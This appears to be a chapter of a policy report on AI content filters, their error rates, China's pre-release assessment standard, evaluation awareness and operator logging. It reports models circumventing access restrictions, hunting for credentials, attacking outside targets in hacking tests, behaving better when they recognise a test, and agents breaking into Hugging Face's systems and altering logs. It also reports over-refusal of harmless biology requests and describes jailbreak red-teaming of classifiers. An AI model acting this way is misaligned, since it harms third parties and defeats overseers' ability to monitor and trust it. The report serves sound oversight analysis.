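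A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be unlawful. It can recognise a threat that contains no banned word, but someone has to produce the labelled examples, and each check usually takes some computing power. The kind that needs the least is a probe, which uses numbers the main model has already computed while writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on one open-weight model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model. An operator that rents its model over an API can't add a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal numbers.

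A model-based judge is a general language model that reads a written policy and decides whether a text breaks it. The operator can change the rules by rewriting the policy, without retraining the judge. But the judge may be as large as the model it checks, which makes it slow and expensive, and it is also a generative model that makes mistakes. *PL-Guard* treats the verdicts of such judges as estimates because they can be biased or unreliable.

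Human reviewers can look up a fact, ask a colleague or understand a joke. But if each reviewer checked 500 answers a day, checking 100 million answers a day would take 200,000 reviewers, and users would wait minutes or hours for a reply. An operator can realistically use people only for complaints, spot checks and doubtful cases.

Delay also depends on when the filter runs. Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a filter that waits for a complete 500-token answer delays it by ten seconds. A streaming filter avoids this delay by updating its score with every token and cutting the answer off when the score gets too high, but by then the user has read the beginning. The surrounding software also has to stop the output when the filter raises an alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports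 that in one test at Anthropic, a software flaw let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the alarm.

### Why a good filter blocks mostly lawful answers

A filter can let an unlawful answer through (a missed detection) or block a lawful one (a false alarm). Its recall is the share of unlawful answers it blocks, and its precision is the share of blocked answers that are unlawful.

Suppose a service gives 100 million answers a day, of which one in 10,000 is unlawful. That makes 10,000 unlawful answers and 99,990,000 lawful ones. A filter catches 99% of the unlawful answers and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the lawful ones. Each day it therefore:

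- catches 9,900 unlawful answers
- misses 100 unlawful answers
- blocks about 500,000 lawful answers.

Only about 2% of what it blocks is unlawful. In general, if b is the share of all answers that are unlawful, r is the recall and f is the share of lawful answers that the filter blocks, then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Precision is low in the example because b is tiny. In a test where half the answers were unlawful, the same filter would have a precision of 99.5%. A seller could truthfully advertise that figure, but for an operator that bought the filter, it would still block about 50 lawful answers for every unlawful one.

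Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even more misleading. The filter in the example is 99.5% accurate, but a filter that never blocks anything would be 99.99% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 10,000 unlawful answers. For this reason, *CHILLGuard* (2026), which introduces a Chinese-language filter, uses a score that combines recall and precision as its main measure instead of accuracy.

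*Bielik Guard* (2026) reports a precision of about 78% for its own Polish-language filter, and 32%, 14% and 11% for three others. The developers ran this comparison themselves, so their filter's lead may be overstated. But the low figures for the others are similar to what one would calculate when unlawful content is rare.

### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the service blocks an answer. Lowering the threshold catches more unlawful answers but also blocks more lawful ones. The table shows three settings for the example service. The middle row is the original setting, and the other two are invented to show the pattern.

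| Threshold | Unlawful answers caught | Lawful answers blocked | Unlawful answers missed per day | Lawful answers blocked per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.05% | 1,000 | About 50,000 | 15% |
| Middle | 99% | 0.5% | 100 | About 500,000 | 2% |
| Low | 99.9% | 5% | 10 | About 5 million | 0.2% |

Lowering the filter's threshold from high to middle blocks about 500 more lawful answers for each extra unlawful answer caught. Lowering it from middle to low blocks about 50,000 more lawful answers for each extra unlawful one. An operator that faces a fine for every unlawful answer, but none for blocking lawful ones, has a reason to choose the low threshold, because its users bear most of the loss from blocked answers.

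Some filters let developers choose the level of strictness. Qwen3Guard, for instance, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. *TWGuard* (2026) tests strict and loose versions of it, and predicts that the strict one will catch more harmful requests but also raise more false alarms.

Adding a second, more accurate filter can sharply reduce the number of lawful answers blocked while letting through slightly more unlawful ones. Suppose the second filter checks only the 509,850 answers that the filter in the example flags each day, and that it confirms 99% of the unlawful ones and clears 99% of the lawful ones. The service then blocks 9,801 unlawful answers and about 5,000 lawful ones, so the unlawful share of blocked answers rises from 2% to 66%. It also misses 199 unlawful answers instead of 100, because it now blocks an answer only if both filters flag it. Real filters would probably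 do worse, since a lawful answer wrongly flagged by one is likely to be wrongly flagged by the other.

This arrangement also saves computing power, because the more compute-intensive filter checks only about 0.5% of the traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version for Google's Gemini models with two thresholds. A probe that needs little computing power classifies the clear cases, and a language model that needs more classifies those that fall between the thresholds. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model and so uses more computing power.

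### The best published defences

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of filters for a large commercial service. Its Constitutional Classifiers start from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes thousands of questions and answers of both kinds, and software translates and rephrases them to add variety. Anthropic then uses these examples to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. When a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

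Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for success. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

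The developers then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and trained a new version that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to less than 5%. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. The refusal figure rests on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Human testers had attacked only the prototype, so the best evidence that the filters resist attacks and the best evidence that they are usable came from two different systems.

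The 2026 successor closes that gap by reading each answer together with the question, because a reply such as "yes, the second one" can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked. A probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system increases computation by about 1%.

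Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries and calls it an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues define it more cautiously as the share of all queries refused, which may include some that deserved refusal, so the real false alarm rate could be lower than 0.05% but is very unlikely to be higher. In their comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of queries, which would make the drop about a third. The new system reduces computing much more, to 3.5% of what the old one needed.

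These good results mostly answer the complaint that reliable filters cost too much or ruin the service. But Anthropic measured them on its own products. Also, a filter that flags 0.05% of 100 million answers a day flags 50,000, and if 100 of those were dangerous, its precision would be 0.2%.

### Narrow filters and broad laws

All of these figures concern weapons capable of mass harm. Requests about such weapons are probably among the easier ones to filter, because few people have a lawful reason to ask how to scale up production of a nerve agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that categories of misuse with few harmless applications may be easier to defend against. It adds that a company may design an extra monitor for one category and leave others much less protected.

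Many of the 31 risks in China's recommended standard are close to lawful subjects that people ask about every day, such as ethnic customs, religious history, business competitors and corrupt officials. An operator might build a separate filter for each risk, with each blocking 0.05% of traffic, as Anthropic's does. If no two filters blocked the same answer, together they would block 1.55% of traffic, or 1.55 million answers a day in the example. Filters for political rumours or trade secrets are unlikely to be that precise.

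Sharma and colleagues provide a little direct evidence that filters raise more false alarms when they cover more subjects. When they applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the false alarm rate was about 1.74%, compared with an increase of 0.38 percentage points for chemical weapons alone. The successor covers all four at a much lower rate, so better engineering can reduce these false alarms. This doesn't show that engineering can do the same for defamation, where the difficulty is different.

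Tests for other languages and legal systems are also less thorough. *CHILLGuard* translated its non-Chinese test sets into Chinese. A translated set can show whether a filter recognises insults or threats, but it probably contains few examples of what Chinese law specifically bans.

### What independent tests found

A filter adds protection only when it catches something the model would otherwise have answered. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured how often several publicly available filters do this, using 647 harmful requests in different versions and setting each filter to flag 1% of harmless requests. In the hardest condition, four text filters caught between 4% and 55% of the harmful requests that the model answered. All four did better on requests that the model refused anyway.

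Letting the filters flag up to 10% of harmless requests narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Combining filters helped little, because most pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. This weakens the argument that several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one, at least for filters of this kind. But one filter's recall on the requests the model answered rose from 24% to 89% after further training on suitable examples, so its weakness was partly due to how developers had trained it.

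Karne's results show that an operator can't download a well-known filter and assume that its published recall will hold for what the operator's own model would let through. They don't show that Anthropic's figures are wrong, because his text filters check only the request, whereas Anthropic's successor system also checks the answer.

Determined users still sometimes get past filters. By October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's testers had got past the filters of every system they had examined.

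### The lawful requests that filters block

Over-blocking most affects people whose ordinary work resembles something forbidden. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the protein involved: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous germ, and one from a germ or toxin under the strictest controls. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. Every model received the same requests, so the differences reflect the companies' choices about models, filters and thresholds.

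The models that refused most often weren't always the best at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate for the harmless proteins from its rate for the most dangerous ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787 out of 1, but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dangerous requests, so the drop came mainly from refusing more harmless ones. The test covers only one scientific field. It also counts refusals by the model together with blocks by filters, so it can't show which caused a particular refusal.

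Filters over-block partly because they learn to react to alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) warns that a filter that focuses on these words without considering context may flag harmless requests. For example, the word "kill" could lead a filter to block a programmer who asks how to kill a process on a computer.

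False alarms, like missed faults, add up over an agent's steps. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each step, it will stop about 18% of 20-step tasks.

Companies sometimes accept over-blocking deliberately. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected the model's biology filters to produce "a high number of false positives" and accepted this because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. It has also acknowledged that the model's safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous, out of caution. According to Anthropic's support page, a less capable model may answer a request that the filters block. A biologist then gets a weaker answer instead of none, which makes each false positive less disruptive and lets the company set a stricter threshold.

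Telling users when a filter intervenes can make the trade-off worse. Anthropic at first hid a safeguard that restricted the use of Fable 5 for developing frontier AI models. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. After complaints, it apologised and made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. A law that requires operators to disclose when a filter has intervened may therefore increase over-blocking somewhat, though users can see the block and complain.

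### What the text doesn't show

Even a filter that interpreted every sentence correctly would make some mistakes, because whether content is lawful can depend on facts outside the text. Suppose a chatbot writes that a named pharmacist was convicted of fraud in 2019. The sentence is probably lawful if the conviction is real, but it may be defamatory if the model invented it. A filter that checks only the text must classify the sentence the same way in both cases.

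If 70% of a chatbot's accusations of crimes against private individuals are true and the filter can't tell which, then no threshold will let it block the false 30% without also blocking the true 70%. The filter needs information from outside the text, such as court records. Checking them takes time, and the records may be incomplete or refer to someone else with the same name. The operator could instead forbid its chatbot to accuse private individuals of crimes, but then a journalist couldn't use it to summarise a public trial.

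Context also makes outputs hard for filters to judge. A racist slogan serves a different purpose in a recruitment leaflet than in a school lesson about propaganda. Anthropic's newer system reads the whole conversation, which helps, but users often don't mention their purpose and can misstate it. Whether a page copied from a novel infringes copyright may depend on a licence that appears nowhere in the chat.

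Whether an answer is lawful can also depend on what the user later does with it. A made-up news report about a mayor's resignation may be harmless as a private draft for a comedy sketch, but illegal disinformation if the user posts it as real news on the eve of an election. The operator's filter has to allow or block the report before the user does anything with it. A social network that later hosts the post is in a better position to judge, because it can see how the user presents the report and who is reading it.

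### What a duty to review everything can mean

A law that requires operators to review all content could mean every answer must go through an automatic check. Large operators can already do this, and Anthropic's probe does it with very little extra computation. If the law instead means a person must read every answer, the service in the example would need its 200,000 reviewers and couldn't realistically operate. If it means no unlawful answer may get through, it imposes a result duty, which no filter described here could meet.

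Operators can meet a duty to run a check, but the duty requires almost nothing unless the law also specifies how well the check must work. An operator could comply by using a list of only ten banned words. A regulator could fix this by setting maximum error rates, for example by requiring a filter to miss no more than 1% of unlawful answers and block no more than 0.5% of lawful ones. China's recommended standard already sets thresholds for keyword lists and refusals.

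The regulator needs to set targets for both the share of unsafe content caught and the false alarm rate, because an operator could meet the first alone by blocking everything, or the second alone by blocking nothing. *BabelSafe* (2026), a comparison of 11 multilingual filters, handles the same problem by highlighting low false alarm rates only for filters that catch at least half of the unsafe content. With targets, an operator knows in advance what it has to achieve, and users' access to lawful answers has some legal protection.

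An error target permits some unlawful output. In the example, a 1% target allows 100 unlawful answers a day, or 36,500 a year, and a pharmacist slandered in one of them is still harmed even if the filter caught the other 99%. An average can also hide a serious failure, because a filter that catches 9,900 crude insults but misses 100 sets of instructions for making explosives meets the target.

A regulator can address much of this by setting a separate, stricter target for each grave category. The law can also limit the protection an operator gets from meeting the target. It might spare the operator a fine but still treat the output as unlawful, so the operator would have to remove the false accusation and compensate the pharmacist. Legislators may still refuse to publish any tolerated rate for material such as sexual images of children. They could keep an absolute ban on it and accept that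 filters would also block a lot of lawful material.

Checking whether an operator meets its target is harder than setting the target. In the example, a random sample of a million answers that passed the filter would contain only about one that the filter should have blocked. The regulator would have to find that answer among the lawful ones, and would need many such samples to estimate the miss rate with any confidence. Testing the filter on a few thousand unlawful examples takes much less work, but the result holds only for material similar to the examples.

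## Whether a test before release shows how a service will behave afterwards

A provider has to assess a chatbot before filing it with the Chinese authorities, and the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 describes how. The standard gives numbers for most of the steps, so a reader can work out what a passing result proves.

### The assessment step by step

The provider first checks its training data. It can't use a source, such as a website or an open-source dataset, if more than 5% of a random sample is unlawful or harmful, whether it draws the sample before or after collection. Once it has filtered the data, people check at least 4,000 items of each kind (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of each kind, and 98% must be clean. The threshold for software is probably higher because the software repeats much of what the filters already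 did.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) calls for the provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering all 31 risks and every language and type of output that the service offers. Each of the 17 risks that concern socialist core values or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to only 1,130, so the provider chooses the topics of the remaining 870. It must update the bank at least once a month.

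The provider then asks the model random questions from the bank. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and software does the same using keyword lists or classifiers. The 90% pass rate applies to both tests. The standard defines a model's content as what the model produces before any further processing, so the service's output filter doesn't affect the score. If 10% of the model's answers were bad, a filter that caught 99% of them would cut the share reaching users to 0.1%, but the model would still score 90%.

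A model that refused every question would score 100%, so the provider also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of 300 chosen at random. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic customs, gender and health, and it may refuse no more than 5% of 300 chosen at random. The provider of a specialised chatbot, such as one for tax advice, can leave out subjects the chatbot doesn't deal with and treat questions about them as ones to refuse.

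The standard was developed from TC260-003, the February 2024 technical document that had already set the 5% limit on sources. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is an English translation of that document. The standard has the same thresholds as TC260-003, but some of the tests differ.

| Check | Minimum sample | Required result | Change since 2024 |
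|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, size left open | At most 5% unlawful or harmful | None in the limit |
| Filtered training data, by people | 4,000 items of each kind | At least 96% clean | Was 4,000 items in total |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of each kind | At least 98% clean | Was 10% of the total |
| Answers, graded by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | None |
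| Answers, graded by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | Was two tests, one with keywords and one with a classifier |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | None |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | None |

The 2024 document presented the whole procedure as requirements. The final standard keeps the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass rate in its main text, but moves the other figures in the table to an appendix that CSET translates as "for reference". It also drops a rule that a provider building on another company's model must choose one that has been through filing. The 2024 document required providers to act against a user who entered unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day, while the final standard lets each provider set and publish its own limit.

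### How a model with a serious fault could pass

Suppose a provider's main bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about separatism. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those. A model that answers all 25 with separatist propaganda and makes no other mistake scores 97.5%. The refusal test might not reveal the problem either. If 20 of the 500 questions to refuse concern separatism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that answers those 12 and refuses the rest has a refusal rate of 96%, so it would still pass every test.

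Anyone reading the answers would notice the fault, and the standard separately requires providers to deal with safety problems they find in operation. But the thresholds alone don't reveal it. A separate pass rate for each risk would, though the provider would need to ask many more questions about each risk to measure it well.

A weak model can also pass by luck. A model with a true pass rate of 89% on a very large question bank will reach 90% in about 17% of 1,000-question tests. A provider that drew a new sample after each failure would have about a 60% chance of passing within five attempts. The standard doesn't limit attempts or require a provider to report failures.

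A third problem is that the provider may have trained the model on the test. The standard sensibly recommends collecting questions that make the model misbehave, using them to improve it, and testing it again. But no clause requires the provider to keep those questions out of the bank it uses for the assessment. If the two overlap, a high score may only mean that the model has learned to handle those particular questions.

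### What a clean result proves

Now suppose a model does far better than the standard requires and gives 1,000 acceptable answers out of 1,000. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, and since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3:

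p ≈ 3/n

If a test produces 1,000 answers and none are bad, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of bad answers is 0.3%. At that rate, a service that gives 10 million answers a day would produce 30,000 bad ones a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 30,000. With only 25 clean answers about separatism, the bound for that subject is roughly 12%.

To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the provider needs about 3 million answers without a failure. At 500 answers per working day, 24 people would need about a year to grade them. Software is much faster. If it wrongly flagged 1% of good answers, one person could check the 30,000 false alarms in 60 working days. The software would also miss some bad answers, so the provider would need to test more answers to establish the same bound.

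### Why real use is different from a question bank

More trials only help if they are random draws from the use that the claim is about. A random sample from a question bank supports a claim about the question bank. The failure rate of the service depends on what its users ask:

F = Σₖ wₖ fₖ

Here wₖ is the share of real requests of kind k, and fₖ is the model's failure rate on that kind. In a test, whoever writes the question bank chooses the share of each kind.

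The test can make a service look worse than it is. Suppose one real request in 1,000 resembles the test questions, and the model fails on 10% of those requests and on no others. If the service gives 10 million answers a day, 1,000 of them are bad before filtering. Applying the 10% failure rate to the whole service would give an estimate of a million.

A test before release can also make a service look better than it is. A bank of short, clear questions contains no role-play that drifts towards obscenity over 200 messages, no slang from last week, and no uploaded document with a hidden instruction, so failures on these don't affect the score. Attackers search for an input that works and may share it, so a weakness that ordinary users would hit once in a million requests can cause thousands of failures on the day somebody posts it online. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model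 misbehave, are an extreme case because ordinary questions are unlikely to set one off, so the standard requires providers to check for them regularly.

Developers can narrow the gap by building the test from past use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes two ways to do this. In the first, OpenAI picked difficult conversations from real traffic. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these conversations don't represent average use.

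The second test is closer to a random sample. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had Astra redo the last turn of each one with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) as misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor found no cases in its most serious category, misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan.

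Although the test found no such cases, the 3/n rule implies that they could still occur in up to about one in 18,000 tasks. This limit assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that future tasks resemble the old ones. OpenAI considers the results more informative about its own staff's use than about its customers'. A company launching its first chatbot can't run this kind of test because it has no past traffic.

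### Twenty models under the Chinese rules

Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, tested 20 models with 2,303 questions in Chinese. They took 2,100 from a public set by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped draft the standard. They wrote the other 203 with legal scholars. These cover China's constitution, with 90 on facts, 90 on understanding legal provisions and 23 on practical scenarios. Their criteria came from the 2024 document.

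Three language models graded the answers by majority vote, after legal experts had corrected some of their earlier mistakes. To check the grading, three experts independently labelled 249 answers. The vote matched the experts' majority in 98.8% of cases and caught 95.5% of the non-compliant answers. One of the three models, used alone and without the corrections, matched the experts in 94.4% of cases but caught only 59% of the non-compliant answers. A provider that relied on a single uncorrected grader could easily overestimate its pass rate.

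The experts also disagreed with one another fairly often. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale called Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model near the 90% line may therefore pass or fail depending on who grades it.

Five of the 11 models from outside China met the compliance threshold. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, slightly above the Chinese model Qwen3 (98.0%), and GPT-5.1 scored 95.7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.2% and the older Chinese model Yi-34B 73.2%. On average, Chinese models scored higher in all six categories. Their lead was largest on the constitution and socialist core values, and small on commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets. Cui and colleagues suggest that Yi-34B and the French model Mistral did badly partly because their developers released them before the 2024 document existed.

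The study shows that a test of this kind can distinguish between models, and that models from non-Chinese developers can pass. The study is weaker evidence of how a service would behave. Most of the questions are public, so developers may have trained on them, and the study covers only Chinese text and the versions tested.

The scores also changed when the researchers put extra text in front of the same questions. A hostile persona made the non-Chinese models comply with the rules much less often but had little effect on the Chinese models. An order never to refuse lowered compliance in both groups. A provider that had tested only the plain questions would have missed these drops in compliance.

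### Updates, prompts and tools

A test result applies to the version tested. OpenAI notes that its current scores for older models may differ from those it published at launch, because it may have tested later versions of them.

An update can improve a model overall and still make it worse in some respects. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around restrictions such as access errors in 64% of runs, while Astra did so in 19%. But in the simulated Codex tasks, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour. An operator that switched from Sol to Astra would probably get a safer service, but it couldn't learn about either drawback from Sol's old test results.

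China's standard requires a new assessment after an "important" update but doesn't define "important". Suppose a provider makes 20 small updates, each of which raises the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points. None looks important, but together they lower the pass rate from 92% to 88%, which is below the limit. An operator that rents its model may not learn that the model was updated.

The earlier test is still useful after an update. The provider can put the same questions to both versions and read the answers wherever the verdict changed. This takes little effort and will usually reveal a large shift, but it will probably miss a change in the rate of a rare failure. If failures go from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, a test of 1,000 questions will most likely find none either time.

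Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. An operator that shortens its system prompt could remove such a sentence without realising its effect.

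An operator also cannot assume that an instruction will work equally well on its next model. OpenAI tested a policy on when an agent should ask the user for confirmation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes in simulated office work from 18.8% to 8.0%. With Astra, the rate was already 3.4% without the policy and fell only to 3.0% with it.

The case for testing a service again from the start is clearest when the service gains new tools. For example, an insurer's chatbot may have held a million conversations without a problem while it could only talk. If the insurer then lets it send emails, those conversations are no evidence of which emails it will send.

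### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead when the model can distinguish it from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) explains that the model may then look safer partly because it has detected the test.

Models' awareness of being tested became a practical problem in 2025. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that signs of this awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% of test runs during an experimental training run. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic's model recognised many of its alignment tests and would then "generally behave unusually well".

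The figures for 2026 are higher, though they come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. Apollo had three days to examine Astra before its release. In 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Because Astra so often showed this awareness and the testing time was so short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model had remarked too often that it was being tested.

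How much this distorts a result depends on what the model does with its suspicion. Suppose it recognises a share a of its tests, behaves perfectly in those, and fails in the others at its real rate. If testers measure a failure rate of m, the real rate is:

f = m / (1 − a)

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves safely in those. If *a* is 50%, the real failure rate is twice the measured one and 1,000 clean answers count as only 500, which testers can correct for. If *a* is 99%, the real rate is 100 times the measured one, and the test is practically useless. But *a* is hard to measure, because testers mostly count the cases where a model writes that it is being tested, and a model may recognise a test without saying so in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined six models, and in all of them a simple classifier could partly separate test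 prompts from real ones using the model's internal computations. This shows that the models hold information that distinguishes tests from real use, but not that they act on it.

Even the measured rates are unreliable. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the ranking of models can change depending on which model produced the examples of real use. A prompt that works well for identifying tests with one model can give results close to chance with another.

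Other evidence suggests that recognising a test often makes little difference to how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from this year. One found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and the other that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. When Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signs of recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly helping with misuse, and other behaviour changed little, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Part of the increase may have a harmless explanation, because the suspicion that helps the model recognise a test might also help it spot a real user with bad intentions.

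OpenAI's results on simulated Codex tasks support the same conclusion. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. So test awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result, at least when the model expresses that awareness in its reasoning.

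A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its hacking exercises were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, the 12% overstates the danger. But a model like that is still dangerous if it can mistake real targets for fake ones. In earlier real incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before doing damage.

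Test recognition is probably a smaller problem for ordinary chatbots. If a tester sends exactly the text that a user would send, with the same system prompt and settings, the model cannot distinguish the test from real use. Recognition can distort a result only where the two differ. This is most likely for agents, because it is hard to simulate a whole company's computers convincingly. The 2024 Chinese document contained a warning about AI that might deceive people, but the final standard omits it, and none of the standard's tests checks whether a model has recognised that it is being assessed.

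### Better ways to test

Repeating a test accounts for updates and changed prompts if the operator tests the whole service each time, not only the model. Repetition does not cover questions missing from the question bank.

Secret questions stop a provider from training on the test. A regulator could keep its own bank of questions, or a developer could keep some material out of training. Half the prompts in OpenAI's tests of resistance to known manipulation tricks come from an attacking model that the company never used to produce training data. Secret material can still leak, however. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding 11 more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. With the leaked material blocked, the model still got eight of the 11 right, so the leak had little effect on the score.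 A regulator's questions would also stop being secret once it sent them to a service that the provider runs, because the provider can read them in its logs.

A secret test may still be easy for a model to recognise. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark partly to measure how easily models recognise other tests, so evaluators could find and fix the most obvious ones.

Outside evaluators have less reason to keep drawing samples until the model passes, and they think of different tests. OpenAI planted tempting targets around some very hard hacking problems, and Astra attacked none of the targets. The UK AI Security Institute tried a different situation and got the 60 attacks in 499 runs. OpenAI had already cautioned that seeing no attacks in its test was limited evidence. But outsiders need time and access, and Apollo's three days weren't enough. China's 2024 document let providers either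 hire an assessor or do the assessment themselves. If they did it themselves, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment had to sign the report. The final standard has no rule about signatures and mentions outside assessors only as possible users of the standard.

Sampling live traffic is the only one of these methods that draws directly from real use, but it starts after release, when failures reach users. A gradual release exposes fewer people to those failures. If the service with 10 million answers a day first opens to 1% of its users, it produces 3 million answers in 30 days. If a reliable check finds no failures among them, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one in a million on the failure rate for those users. If the true rate is one in a million, about three people will have seen a bad answer by then. The provider still has to get 3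 million answers graded, and the first users may not be typical, since attackers have more to gain from waiting for the full launch. If the provider updates the model during the month, the count starts again.

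## Whether developers can see what their systems are doing in operation

Sampling live traffic reveals a fault only if the operator has kept a record of it and someone recognises what the record means. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, and in the two best-documented cases the company's records contained the evidence well before anyone there understood it.

### What an operator can record

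The basic record is a log like the one the insurer's claims assistant keeps. Staff can use it to reconstruct an event once they know something happened. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events after its July break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But a log doesn't flag the one harmful conversation among a million harmless ones, and it contains only what someone set the software to record.

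Agents can also tamper with records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face case. It estimates that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of them, though only on a small scale. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both findings could be true if the monitors used a separate record. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping a copy of the records where the agent can't change it.

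Somebody then has to read the records. If a reviewer reads a random share s of them, the chance of including at least one of k bad ones is:

P = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

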